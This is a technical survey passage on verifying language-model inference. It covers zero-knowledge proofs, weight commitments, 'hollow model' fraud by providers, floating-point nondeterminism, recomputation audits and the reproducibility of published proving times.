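Xue and colleagues proved that removals that follow their rules preserve the set of accepted witnesses. They formalised the argument in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and Rocq also checks a certificate for each set of removals. The tool keeps any constraint whose type the rules do not cover.

They also tested the finished circuits for programming errors. For each removed lookup, they took an honest witness, changed one value so that the original circuit would reject it, and checked that the smaller circuit rejected it too. The two circuits gave the same result in all 362 billion trials.

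This number offers limited reassurance because each trial changed only one value. Suppose the tool had wrongly removed both range checks from the example with *x* and *y*. If *x* = 4 and *y* = 6, a trial that changed *x* to −5 would break the sum, and the circuit would reject the witness. The test would never try −5 and 15 together, which have the same sum as 4 and 6. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on the proofs for safety against a determined attacker.

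A customer can check the removals independently by generating the circuit from the published architecture and repeating the analysis, because the tool doesn't use the weights and its code is public. The developer must run the analysis again after any change to the network or the compiler, because a check that was redundant may become necessary.

### A smaller circuit can still be wrong

The method preserves the meaning of the original circuit, so it cannot show that the original was right. If the original accepts a false output or rejects an honest input, the smaller circuit does too.

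For example, in a zkml division gadget with the divisor 16, two constraints already keep the remainder between 0 and 32, so the tool removes a third check on it. This doesn't show that 0 to 32 is the correct range. The gadget appears to round to the nearest integer by working with doubled numbers, in which case the remainder should be at most 31. The 32 may be only loose notation in the paper, but if the circuit accepted it, a prover could lower some outputs by one unit in both the original and the smaller circuit.

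Xue and colleagues wanted to test their tool on circomlib-ml, a commonly cited collection of neural network gadgets for Circom, but found that its gadgets omit checks needed for soundness. They added checks modelled on zkml's before using it. They do not list the missing checks or present a forged proof, but unlike the faults in the Axiom, stwo-cairo and OpenVM cases, this one is in code written for machine learning. Their tool would not have detected it because it looks only for unnecessary checks.

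## Does a valid proof show that the advertised model was run?

If the circuit contains every constraint it needs and nobody can forge a proof, a valid proof shows that the output was computed from the weights the provider committed to. Gong and colleagues call this guarantee "commitment-relative". Those weights may not be the weights of a model the customer knows from elsewhere. An advertisement usually claims more, such as a model's name, size or test score.

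South and colleagues point out that a proof made after the answer shows only that the provider has a model with the committed hash that can produce this answer from this input. Another program may have produced the answer originally. Since the answer is the same either way, the difference matters mainly to a customer who is paying for a large model's work.

### Matching a commitment to a known model

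A commitment to a model's weights does not include the model's name. A provider could take the published weights of Llama-3.1-405B, train them further to favour a sponsor's products, commit to the result and still call it Llama-3.1-405B. The architecture would be unchanged and every proof would be valid. Cantina therefore advises developers to prove outputs against a committed model, not a model name.

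When the weights are public, as they are for Llama-3.1-405B, anyone can check that the provider committed to the advertised model by downloading the weights, computing the commitment and comparing it with the provider's. The provider has to publish its quantisation rule, because a different scale gives different integers and so a different commitment. It also has to disclose any random number used to hide the weights, which does no harm because the weights are already public. If the two commitments match, the provider cannot prove answers from any other weights.

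Nobody outside the company can do the same for a closed model. An auditor with access to the weights could compute the commitment and sign it, but customers would then have to trust the auditor. Special hardware doesn't remove this dependence. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which a protected part of the processor hashes the weights at startup and the verifier compares the hash with an expected value, which somebody still has to supply.

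Customers also need to know that they all have the same commitment. Otherwise a provider could commit to a good model for auditors and a cheaper one for everybody else. A dated public list of commitments would prevent this and show when the provider changed its model.

### Hollow models

For closed models, Gong and colleagues found an attack that a binding commitment does not prevent. The architecture is usually public and the weights private. A dishonest provider that owns a small model can declare a larger architecture and fill it with weights that make it compute exactly what the small model computes. The provider then answers customers with the small model and, when someone asks for a proof, proves that the large one gives the same answer.

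Depth is the easier dimension to fake. Each layer of a language model calculates a correction and adds it to its input. If the weights make the correction zero for every input, the layer changes nothing, and the server can skip it because it already knows the output. The proof remains valid because the circuit checks only that the addition is correct. For an input value of 4, it checks that 4 + 0 = 4.

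A model can also have width it doesn't use. Its layers pass on long lists of numbers, and suitable weights can make part of each list repeat the rest or go unused, so the list carries no more information than a shorter one. Getting this exactly right is harder because operations such as normalisation mix the numbers in a list. Gong and colleagues show which properties of these operations make it possible. Their method for width fails with one older way of encoding word positions, in which the circuit fixes the values, but the method for depth still works.

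The provider has to prepare all this before it publishes the commitment, because it cannot hollow out a model it has already committed to. The two models also have to match on every prompt. The attack does not apply to public weights, because the real Llama-3.1-405B is not hollow and a hollow imitation would have a different commitment.

Gong and colleagues tested the attack with the zkGPT proof method. They declared a small model with 6 layers and a width of 512 as one with 12 layers and a width of 1,024, which gives the layers about eight times as many weights. Apart from the layers, widths and proof sizes, the figures are multiples of those for the honest small model:

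| | Honest small model | Hollow model | Honest large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared layers | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Declared width | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Time to process the prompt | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Time to generate the answer | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Time to make a proof | 1 | 4.81 | 4.74 |
| Proof size | 45.6 KB | 88.3 KB | 88.3 KB |

The hollow model takes 58% less time than an honest large model to process the prompt and 68% less to generate the answer. It saves no time on proofs, since the prover still has to fill in the values for all 12 layers. A provider that had to prove every answer would save only a small part of its total computing time, because proving takes far longer than answering. The attack saves the largest share of time under the sampled audits described earlier, where most answers need no proof.

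The experiment used 64-token prompts on an ordinary desktop processor and covered only one combination of sizes. It confirms that the method works but does not show how much a commercial service with models a thousand times larger would save.

### Is a hollow model a fraud worth committing?

Gong and colleagues stress that the attack does not exploit a flaw in the soundness of zero-knowledge proofs. The proven statement is true, because the declared architecture with the committed weights does give that output. The mistake is to treat the proof as evidence of computational work. They quote the glossaries of two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, which describe such proofs as covering details like a model's size and parameters.

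The reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that providers have a motive to overstate a model's size. They argued that customers often judge a model by its answers and may notice if a small model is sold as a very large one, while a modest exaggeration may save the provider too little to be worthwhile. Gong and colleagues reply that modest exaggeration is the realistic case, since small savings add up at a large service. A provider that sells good answers at a fair price gains little by lying about size, but the lie is worthwhile when the price, a quota or the provider's reputation depends on the number of weights. Gong and colleagues also knew of no company that sold real-time zero-knowledge proofs of language-model answers, so the attack is a warning to designers rather than a report of current fraud.

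One defence, making the provider prove that its weight matrices are not all zeros, would add work for every matrix, and Gong and colleagues expect that an attacker could find other weights that pass the test and still allow a shortcut. A guarantee would require a proof that no shortcut exists, which they consider difficult in general.

They also suggest that an auditor could check the model's behaviour by sending unusually hard prompts, comparing answers to rephrased questions, or switching off parts of the model and measuring how much the answers change. If switching off half the layers never changes an answer, those layers contribute nothing to the answers. This last test needs its own proofs, made with the same commitment and a circuit that leaves out those layers, because otherwise the provider can invent the results. Even then, a provider that knows the test can choose weights that pass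 it, so such checks make cheating harder but don't rule it out.

### Proving a benchmark score

The scheme of South and colleagues gives customers evidence of a model's quality by attaching a test score to the hash of its weights. They describe a vendor that adjusts a model for safety, reports the good safety results and then serves the unadjusted version because it performs better. The vendor could not prove that the unadjusted version's answers came from the model whose hash appears with the safety results. For a hollow model, the score would show how well the small model inside it performs, but it would not reveal the deception about size, because benchmark results are a poor guide to the number of weights.

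The scheme requires a lot of computation and storage. In experiments by South and colleagues, proving one token generated by a language model with only 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds, and the prover's key took up 219 GB. At that speed, a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions and one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine. Coding tests are even harder because they need a proof for every token of the program the model writes and, if the developer wants to keep the program secret, another proof that it runs correctly.

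The developer also has to choose how much to publish. If it publishes every individual answer, outsiders can check things it did not report, but competitors can use the answers to train a copy of the model. Publishing only a single proved score avoids that risk but can hide a serious fault. South and colleagues mention face recognition, where a good overall score may hide much worse results for some groups of people.

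A provider may also get a good score by training on the test questions. Kang and colleagues' protocol for buyers makes this harder by keeping the questions secret until the provider has committed to the weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes attacks that use forged data against model certification, and finds that this protocol withstands them.

*zkLLMPoT* applies the same order to language models. The auditor chooses the measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor picks the texts only after that. The estimated proving time for a model with 13 billion weights is 131 seconds per 512-token text, after a one-time commitment that takes about half an hour. These estimates are sums of separate timings of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof may take longer.

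Secret questions can be used only once, because after the auditor reveals them, the developer can train the next version on them. Each new commitment therefore needs new questions. The test also needs enough questions to distinguish similar models. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is too large for that. *zkLLMPoT* also warns against reading such a certificate as a general guarantee of a model's safety, origin or fitness for a particular use.

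### Proving how the model was trained

A proof of training would show where the weights came from. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), it can do so without revealing the weights or the training data. It could also make hollow models harder to build, since their designer constructs the weights directly instead of training them. The proof would also have to cover the starting weights, or the provider could start with a hollow model.

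Proving time is the main obstacle. *zkLLMPoT* cites 882 seconds per training step for the system Kaizen, on an image network with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take 102 days. Balan and colleagues report less than a second per step for another system, zkDL, on a network of similar size but a different design. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights as either network.

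A complete proof of training would make the training method public, because the circuit describes it, and many companies treat that method as a trade secret. The committed data may still be biased, copied without permission or false. Balan and colleagues found no method that fully verified how developers select and process raw data before training, and no system that linked proofs from the original data through to the final answer.

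### What enters the circuit

A proof concerns the input that reaches the circuit, which may differ from what the customer sent. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into *tokens*, numbered pieces of words, which the language model then reads. South and colleagues leave this step outside the proof and assume that the tokeniser is public.

The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. For example, "unhappy" could be one token, or "un" followed by "happy", and both sequences decode to the same word. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) calls the sequence that the tokeniser produces *canonical*. A provider that feeds the model a different sequence may get a different answer and can still produce a valid proof for it. If the provider charges by the token, the price of the same text can also vary with the split.

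If the tokeniser is public, the customer can split the prompt into tokens and compare them with those in the statement. The customer can also convert the answer's tokens back into text, which has only one possible result. The proof must then show that the circuit used those tokens. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) gives each token's row of numbers a public hash, so the verifier can check which rows entered the model. Song includes the lookup of these rows in the proof. Neither method covers the step from text to tokens, so a secret tokeniser would need its own proof.

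Images raise the same problem. Software usually crops and rescales a photograph before passing it to a network. If the provider crops an X-ray so that a tumour falls outside the frame, it can truthfully prove that the network detected no tumour in what remained. The customer can crop the image with a public program, or the provider can prove that step too. Balan and colleagues cite an early system, PhotoProof, that needed 306 seconds for an image of 128 by 128 pixels, and a later one, ZK-IMG, that was about 100 times faster.

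**Hidden instructions.** Most chat services place a *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the provider, before the customer's text. If the statement lists the entire input, the customer can see these instructions, so many providers would prefer to keep them secret by putting them in the witness. But a provider that can choose a new secret prompt for every request can tell the model to reply with any sentence the provider likes. The proof would still be valid, but the customer would learn almost nothing from it.

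The provider should therefore commit to one system prompt in advance and use it for everyone. The hardware system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* does this by tying each output to a fixed system prompt, the model and the inputs. A fixed prompt stops the provider from tailoring the instructions to a request, but the commitment doesn't reveal those instructions, which can still tell the model to recommend the provider's own products. Documents that a service looks up and adds to the prompt also need commitments, and these can't all be fixed in advance.

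A correct calculation on a fake photograph gives a worthless result, so the verifier also needs to know where the input came from. Some cameras now sign their pictures under C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin. Any edit breaks the link to the camera's signature, and if the editing software signs the new version, the verifier has to trust that software. Balan and colleagues describe VerITAS, which instead proves that an edited picture came from a signed original through permitted changes such as cropping. They report similar work on sound, although microphones that sign their recordings were not yet on sale. A signature identifies only the device, so a signed photograph could still be of a picture on a screen.

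### Who chooses the random seed?

If a provider can pick the seed for a model's random choices after reading the prompt, it can run the model repeatedly and keep the answer it prefers. For example, if a loan assessment model rejects an applicant in 5% of runs, the provider needs about 20 attempts on average to get a rejection. It then proves only that run, and the proof is valid because the committed model does give that answer with that seed.

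Both sides can choose the seed together. The provider commits to a secret random number, the customer sends another with the prompt, and a hash of the two becomes the seed, so neither side can steer the result. The provider could still pretend that a request had failed and ask the customer to resend it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which also requires a seed that the checked party cannot influence, therefore calls for a limit on retries.

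A fair seed helps only if the verifier also checks how the provider used it. If a proof covers only the model's scores for the next token, the provider can still choose the token. The statement being proved should therefore include the selection rule and settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Real services complicate this rule with techniques such as *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. *DiFR* (2025) checks answers by repeating the calculation with the same random numbers instead of proving it. It did not test speculative decoding and notes that each variant would need a slightly different checking procedure. A proof circuit would also have to implement the variant the provider uses.

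## Does the proved calculation match the model that users are served?

A provider normally runs a language model in floating-point arithmetic on graphics cards, while most proofs cover a version that uses whole numbers. The proved answer can differ from the served one for two reasons. Converting the model to whole numbers (quantisation) changes the function it computes, so the converted model may answer the same prompt differently. The floating-point model may also give different answers to the same prompt from one run to the next, because its rounding errors depend on the machine and how busy it is.

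### The whole-number model is a different function

The example neuron's exact output was 0.275, but its circuit proved 0.25. Published tests suggest that such errors do little harm to average performance. *ZKTorch* (2025), which presents a compiler for many kinds of network, uses 10 bits of quantisation for most models and 12 for the language model GPT-J. It reports accuracy matching that of the ordinary versions in MLPerf, an industry benchmark.

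*TeleSparse*, by Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, reports an accuracy loss of about 1% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The loss comes from rounding and from removing many of the network's weights, which their method does to reduce the computation needed for the proof.

An average score does not show how many individual answers changed. If quantisation turns 50 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, the score stays the same even though 100 answers changed.

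A small change in a language model's scores can alter the whole text. Suppose a model scores "approved" at 7.31 and "declined" at 7.29 for the next word. If quantisation moves the scores to 7.29 and 7.30, the model writes "declined" instead of "approved". It then uses that word as input for the rest of the text, so, as *Sable* points out, one different choice changes every later token.

*DiFR* compares tokens one at a time, always after the same preceding text, and often finds that more than 95% still match after a small change to the model's settings. If each token had an independent 5% chance of changing, only 0.6% of 100-token answers would be unchanged.

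The changed answers may be just as good, but a proof for one text does not verify a different text. In the escrow protocol of Kang and colleagues, a provider that served the answer computed in floating point but could prove only the one computed in whole numbers would lose its deposit without having cheated.

### Why the same model can give different answers

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets its size. The 16-bit format FP16 has only about three decimal digits, so near its largest value, 65,504, it can represent only every 32nd whole number. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show what this does to a sum of three numbers:

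> (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
>
> 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, −65,504 + 1 is exactly −65,503. FP16 cannot represent that number and rounds it to −65,504, so the 1 is lost.

A graphics card splits the long sums in a neural network into parts and adds the parts in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one card and gets results identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common assumption that the order of addition is random because the parts finish at unpredictable times. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that outputs vary because changes in server load change the batch size.

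**Batch size.** A server processes requests from several customers together in a *batch*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size changes how the graphics card splits its sums, and so the order of addition. A customer who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get different answers, depending on how many other requests are in the batch. In one test that *DiFR* cites, Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times with random choices switched off and produced 80 different texts.

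Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the number of other requests in the batch affected the result, but their content did not. The effect also varied with the length of the text. When the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference because the software split the sums the same way regardless.

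A software update can change a model's internal values. A *kernel* is a program that carries out one operation on a graphics card. NVIDIA's libraries contain many kernels for matrix multiplication and select one according to the size of the matrices, but a new version may select a different one. Cankaya measured differences of 1–5% in these values between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, but none between versions 12.8 and 12.9 on the same type of card.

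The GPU circuits that multiply matrices add up products in groups, and the group size differs between hardware generations. Badash and colleagues found that the A100 adds the first eight products, then adds the next eight to that total, while the newer H100 adds all 16 at once. Suppose the first product is 268,435,456, the second is −268,435,456, the ninth is 1 and the rest are 0. The A100 gets 0 from the first group, then adds 1 to get 1. The H100 adds the 1 together with the two large numbers, without enough digits to preserve it, and gets 0.

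Machines can also get different results for *a* × *b* + *c*, because some round only at the end and others also round after the multiplication. Results for exponentials and square roots also differ, because graphics cards approximate them with built-in tables.

All these causes are predictable if one knows the set-up. Results are truly random when a kernel uses *atomic additions*, which add numbers to a total in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya found this only in some kernels that convert a model's integer weights back to floating-point numbers before the calculation. One such kernel made the model Qwen 3 8B give different scores on repeated runs, and switching to another kernel fixed this.

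### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A computation is *deterministic* if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is *bitwise reproducible* if it gives identical bits on different hardware, such as two types of graphics card.

Tests of EigenAI, a service that makes its answers repeatable, show the difference. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, ran a set of 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines and hashed each prompt together with the model's scores and the answer. All the hashes matched over 10,000 runs. Between an A100 and an H100, none matched, although the scores differed by only about one part in ten million. (A hash changes completely when a single bit changes, so the texts themselves may often have been the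 same.)

A provider can make the results independent of batch size by using *batch-invariant* kernels, which always add in the same order. The reported cost varies widely:

- Cankaya puts the loss for Thinking Machines Lab's kernels at about 20% of the server's throughput, and cites a claim by the company DeepSeek that its own kernels for the V4 models cost very little.
- *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop when one of 11 requests in a batch needed a deterministic answer, because all 11 then had to use the slower kernels.
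- *CoRun* (2026) retains the fast kernels and controls the size and shape of the batches instead. It reports 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving.
- Alves and colleagues report that their kernels reach 95–98% of the speed of NVIDIA's library.

These figures come from different models and workloads, so they do not show which method is best. But they suggest that a provider that controls its own hardware can often make its service deterministic with acceptable overhead.

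Reproducibility across different types of hardware requires further restrictions. The RepOps library produces identical bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA cards and Apple chips. It adds numbers in the same order on every machine, which makes it somewhat slower, and it matches the behaviour of the least capable machine. For example, Apple's graphics chips turn extremely small numbers into 0, so RepOps does the same on all the others. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train a language model so that outsiders can recompute any single training step on their own computer.

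### Why a later proof needs the same calculation

A provider that proves an answer after serving it usually runs the model again to generate the witness. If the model uses integers, the second run gives the same result on any machine, because their sum doesn't depend on the order of addition as long as nothing overflows.

A proof circuit for floating-point arithmetic would have to fix an order of addition. If it computes (65,504 − 65,504) + 1, the only result with a valid proof is 1. A server that honestly calculates the sum in the other order gets 0, which nobody can prove with this circuit. Badash and colleagues therefore treat determinism as a precondition for such proofs, as does Cankaya.

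Audits that check only some layers have the same requirement. If one bit differs when the provider runs the model again, the new values don't match the commitments it published with the answer, and an honest provider appears to have cheated. The provider could save all the intermediate values instead of rerunning the model, but Cankaya considers that infeasible.

### Checking an answer by running the model again

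If the verifier has the weights, it can repeat the calculation itself and doesn't need a proof. But it has to decide how to treat small differences between its result and the original.

*DiFR* describes a statistical test that tolerates differences between the provider's and verifier's calculations. Both use the same seed, which determines a random number for each possible token. The provider adds these numbers to the model's scores and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, adds the same random numbers and checks which token has the highest total at each position.

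Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.20 for "cat", 5.19 for "dog" and 2.10 for "tax". Rounding could explain the gap of 0.01 if the provider wrote "dog", but not the gap of 3.10 if it wrote "tax". The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold taken from honest runs.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The test distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. The test typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens if the provider saved memory by storing the model's *key-value cache*, its intermediate results for earlier tokens, in 8 bits.

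The shared seed makes the test harder to cheat. A simpler test, which measures only how probable the chosen tokens are on average, failed when a cheating provider adjusted the temperature of a degraded model to produce the right average. The *DiFR* test still detected the degraded model.

The test was weaker when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a few thousand tokens were enough for the basic test to tell a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0 on matching hardware, but with different GPU types it could no longer do so reliably. At these sample sizes the test judges a whole batch of text, so it gives little assurance about one short answer.

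A second version of the test needs only two tokens to recognise the 4-bit model. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal values, and the verifier compares it with a record it computes itself. But a provider could write any text and then run the real model over it to get matching values. This version therefore shows that the provider ran the model on the text, but not that the model generated it.

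EigenAI makes the served calculation repeatable by using the same type of GPU, the same software and kernels that add in a fixed order on all its machines. The provider signs a hash of each request and answer and publishes an encrypted copy of both. If anyone challenges an answer within a limited time, a committee runs the model again and compares its output with the provider's byte by byte. The provider loses a deposit if fewer than two-thirds of the committee get the same answer as it did.

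Alves and colleagues write that a single honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but the penalty depends on a vote. They assume that honest verifiers deposited at least two-thirds of the verifiers' money. They also found that faulty memory chips could change results, so providers have to switch on error correction.

**Reproducing a graphics card on another machine.** A verifier may not own the same hardware. To work out how NVIDIA's cards round, Badash and colleagues fed them specially chosen numbers. For example, they found the internal precision by adding a third number to two large products that cancelled each other, and making that number smaller until it disappeared from the result. They then wrote a simulator that reproduces the cards' rounding on an ordinary processor.

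The simulator matched the cards exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. It took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a recent Apple processor. At that speed, simulating the multiplications by Llama-2-7B's 224 weight matrices would take more than three hours for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. Badash and colleagues did not reproduce a complete model. They also used their own kernels in the tests, and a verifier who wants to match a real service has to know the order in which the provider's kernels combine the small blocks.

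Cankaya went further with a program that imitates both the cards and their usual kernels. Running on an ordinary processor, it reproduced a complete run of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 blocks of layers. In the test of an attention block with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million values matched the card's. The program has profiles for several NVIDIA cards, including the A100 and H100.

To make this possible, the provider has to record the type of card, the exact weights, how it divided the model among cards, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the service runs, so the record grows by one whole number per step. The provider can keep using its normal fast kernels unless they contain atomic additions.

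Cankaya estimates that a verifier could check 3,200 randomly chosen texts a day on a few dozen server processors, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. If the provider misreported 0.1% of its texts, this sample would have a 96% chance of catching it. The estimate assumes that imitating the card makes the processor about ten times slower. The Hawkeye simulator is much slower than that, and at its speed the same work would occupy about 16,000 of the Apple processors. Its designers did not try to optimise it, but Cankaya's estimate depends heavily on an efficient emulator.

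Exact recomputation can also leave the provider some freedom to choose the output. When two tokens are almost tied, the batch size may determine which one is chosen, and either result passes if the provider reports the batch size that produced it. A provider could in principle try several batch sizes and keep the answer it prefers. Batch-invariant kernels would prevent this.

### What the methods need and reveal

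| Method | What the provider has to do | What the verifier needs | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Serve the proved function and make the proof | The statement and the commitment to the weights | Only the exact output |
| Statistical comparison | Use an agreed seed | The weights, the prompt and the answer | Small deviations on average |
| Deterministic serving | Use one type of card and fixed software | The weights, the prompt and the same type of card | Identical bits |
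| Bit-exact recomputation | Record the set-up and batch sizes | The weights, the prompt and an emulator or the same type of card | Identical bits |

All three kinds of recomputation require someone other than the provider to have the weights. This isn't a problem for public models such as Llama-3.1-405B, but for a closed model, the customer would have to rely on an auditor whom the provider trusts with its weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the customer check the answer directly.

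A verifier who repeats the calculation has to read the customer's prompt. EigenAI therefore decrypts requests only inside protected hardware, so customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the verifier. Alves and colleagues list the provider as having no access to the plain text either. This can be true only if the provider's own machine is protected in the same way, because the provider runs the model and encrypts the result afterwards.

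Recomputation takes far less work than proving. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, at 803 seconds per token. That is probably much too high, because a single run over the finished answer produces the scores for all its tokens, so one proof could cover the whole answer. The verifier in *DiFR* also uses a single run. Even with one proof, proving would take several minutes, while a server produces the answer in seconds.

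### Serving the whole-number model

The simplest way to make the served and proved calculations agree is to give customers the output of the whole-number model, as *Sable* requires. The provider can then use any hardware and batch size, and every served answer has a valid proof.

The server has to follow the circuit's rules for rounding and lookup tables exactly. Models advertised as quantised usually do not meet this requirement, because many of them only store their weights as integers and still calculate in floating point. The provider should also measure benchmark scores on the version that calculates in integers, since that is the model its customers get.

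Training a model for this kind of arithmetic may reduce the loss of accuracy. Donaghy and colleagues trained their model with 8-bit quantisation from the start, so its weights could adapt to the rounding.

### Proving floating-point arithmetic

A provider that wants to keep its floating-point model could prove the floating-point calculation instead of a whole-number version. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates the time and memory this would take, using an existing method for floating-point operations in proof circuits. For one input token, a single block of a language model would take 33.87 hours to prove, compared with 95.46 seconds using whole-number arithmetic. All 48 blocks would take about 67 days instead of 76 minutes. The floating-point proof would also need about 73 to 139 times as much memory.

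The circuit needs constraints for every step of each floating-point addition: lining up the exponents of the two numbers, adding the numbers, returning the result to standard form and rounding it. With whole numbers, it can add thousands of products and rescale once at the end.

Even this proof might not match the served model. The usual standard for floating-point arithmetic requires rounding to the nearest number by default, but Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's matrix circuits cut off the extra digits. A proof circuit that followed the standard would therefore prove a calculation different from both the whole-number model and the served one. The detailed descriptions of the cards by Cankaya and by Badash and colleagues could serve as a specification for a matching proof circuit, though Badash and colleagues leave the connection to proof systems for future work.

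### Accepting a proved tolerance

The third option is to prove only that the served result lies within a stated distance of a reference calculation. Guo and colleagues' IMMACULATE audits do this for the scores of possible next words. *TAO* (2025) applies the idea without zero-knowledge proofs. It sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on rounding-error theory and measurements. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to a single operation.

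A tolerance lets an honest provider use its normal hardware, but it also lets a dishonest provider choose between words with nearly equal scores. If the scores for "approved" and "declined" are 7.31 and 7.29 and the tolerance is 0.05, the provider can choose either word. If 2% of the tokens in an answer leave a choice between two words, a 600-token answer has about 12 such places, which allow roughly 4,096 different texts. Cankaya warns that a provider could use this freedom to hide a message in ordinary answers.

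Allowing a separate tolerance for each operation also lets a cheating provider build up a large error by pushing every rounding error in the same direction. Honest rounding errors partly cancel out because some are positive and others negative. If each of 1,000 additions may be off by one unit, random errors typically add up to about 32 units, but deliberate ones can reach 1,000. Limiting the error in the model's final scores would prevent this build-up, although the provider could still choose the output word whenever the top two scores were close.

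## Can the published performance results be reproduced and compared?

zkGPT has two published proving times that differ by a factor of almost seven. Qu and colleagues, who built the system, state that it proves an inference by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds. Their exact figure is 21.8 seconds. Sanjaya and colleagues used zkGPT as the baseline for their own system, zkComposer, and measured 147.7 seconds. GPT-2 itself needed only 94.55 milliseconds to respond on the same machine, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long as the answer.

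### One system, two measurements

| | Qu and colleagues | Sanjaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Processor | Intel Xeon, 16 cores | two AMD EPYC, 192 cores |
| Threads | 32 | 192 |
| Memory in the machine | 200 GB | 755 GB |
| Proof size | 101 KB | 109.2 KB |
| Verification time | 0.35 s | 0.33 s |
| Proving time | 21.8 s | 147.7 s |

The 32 tokens are an inference from the matrices that Qu and colleagues describe, which have 32 rows, one for each token.

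The number of threads explains none of the difference. Sanjaya and colleagues repeated their test with 32 threads and got 146.9 seconds. The time hardly falls beyond 16 threads because the threads wait for data from main memory.

The longer prompt explains roughly a factor of two. If proving time were proportional to prompt length, 32 tokens would have taken about 74 seconds on the larger machine, still 3.4 times the original figure. The effect of prompt length may be smaller, since going from 64 to 128 tokens raised the time by only about 52%.

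The two teams may also have timed different things. Sanjaya and colleagues include the commitment to the model's weights in the proving time. Qu and colleagues' breakdown adds up to 21.8 seconds without that commitment: 0.8 seconds to commit to the intermediate values, 8.9 for sumchecks and 12.1 for lookups. Leaving it out is reasonable, because a provider commits to the weights once and reuses the commitment for every answer. But Sanjaya and colleagues do not list the time for that step separately, so a reader cannot subtract it.

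The elliptic curve is another possible cause. Qu and colleagues used BN254. Sanjaya and colleagues name both BN254 and the larger BLS12-381 but don't say which they used for GPT-2. A coordinate on the larger curve fills six 64-bit words instead of four, so multiplying two coordinates takes roughly twice the work.

Memory use suggests that the two programs or their settings differed too. The repeated test needed 240.5 GB for 64 tokens and 269.1 GB for 128. On that trend, 32 tokens would need about 226 GB, more than Qu and colleagues' machine had.

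zkComposer splits the proof into 12 parts, proves them in parallel and finishes in 30.6 seconds. This is 4.83 times as fast as zkGPT on the same machine, but zkComposer looks slower to anyone who compares only headline figures, because the zkGPT paper reports 21.8 seconds.

### The main figures side by side

The table below adds Qu and colleagues' measurements of two other systems. It also includes DeepProve. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, report a rate of 174 tokens per minute instead of a time per proof. Dashes mark missing figures.

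| System | Source | Workload | Hardware | Proving time | Peak memory | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | processor, 32 threads | 4,026 s | — | 7.8 KB |
| zkLLM | Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | A100 graphics card | 15.8 s | — | 126 KB |
| zkGPT | Qu and colleagues | GPT-2, 32 tokens | 16 cores | 21.8 s | — | 101 KB |
| zkGPT | Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 cores | 147.7 s | 240.5 GB | 109.2 KB |
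| zkComposer, parts in parallel | Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 cores | 30.6 s | 211.1 GB | 268.6 KB |
| zkComposer, parts in sequence | Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 cores | 288.5 s | 31.9 GB | — |
| DeepProve | Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2, whole answers | — | 0.34 s per token | — | — |
| NanoZK | Wang | one block of width 128 | one processor, 64 GB | 94.2 s | — | 5.7 KB |
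| NanoZK, projected | Wang | one block of width 768 | graphics card | 68 s | — | 6.9 KB |

All rows except the last are measurements. The two NanoZK rows cover a single block of layers, while the others cover a whole model.

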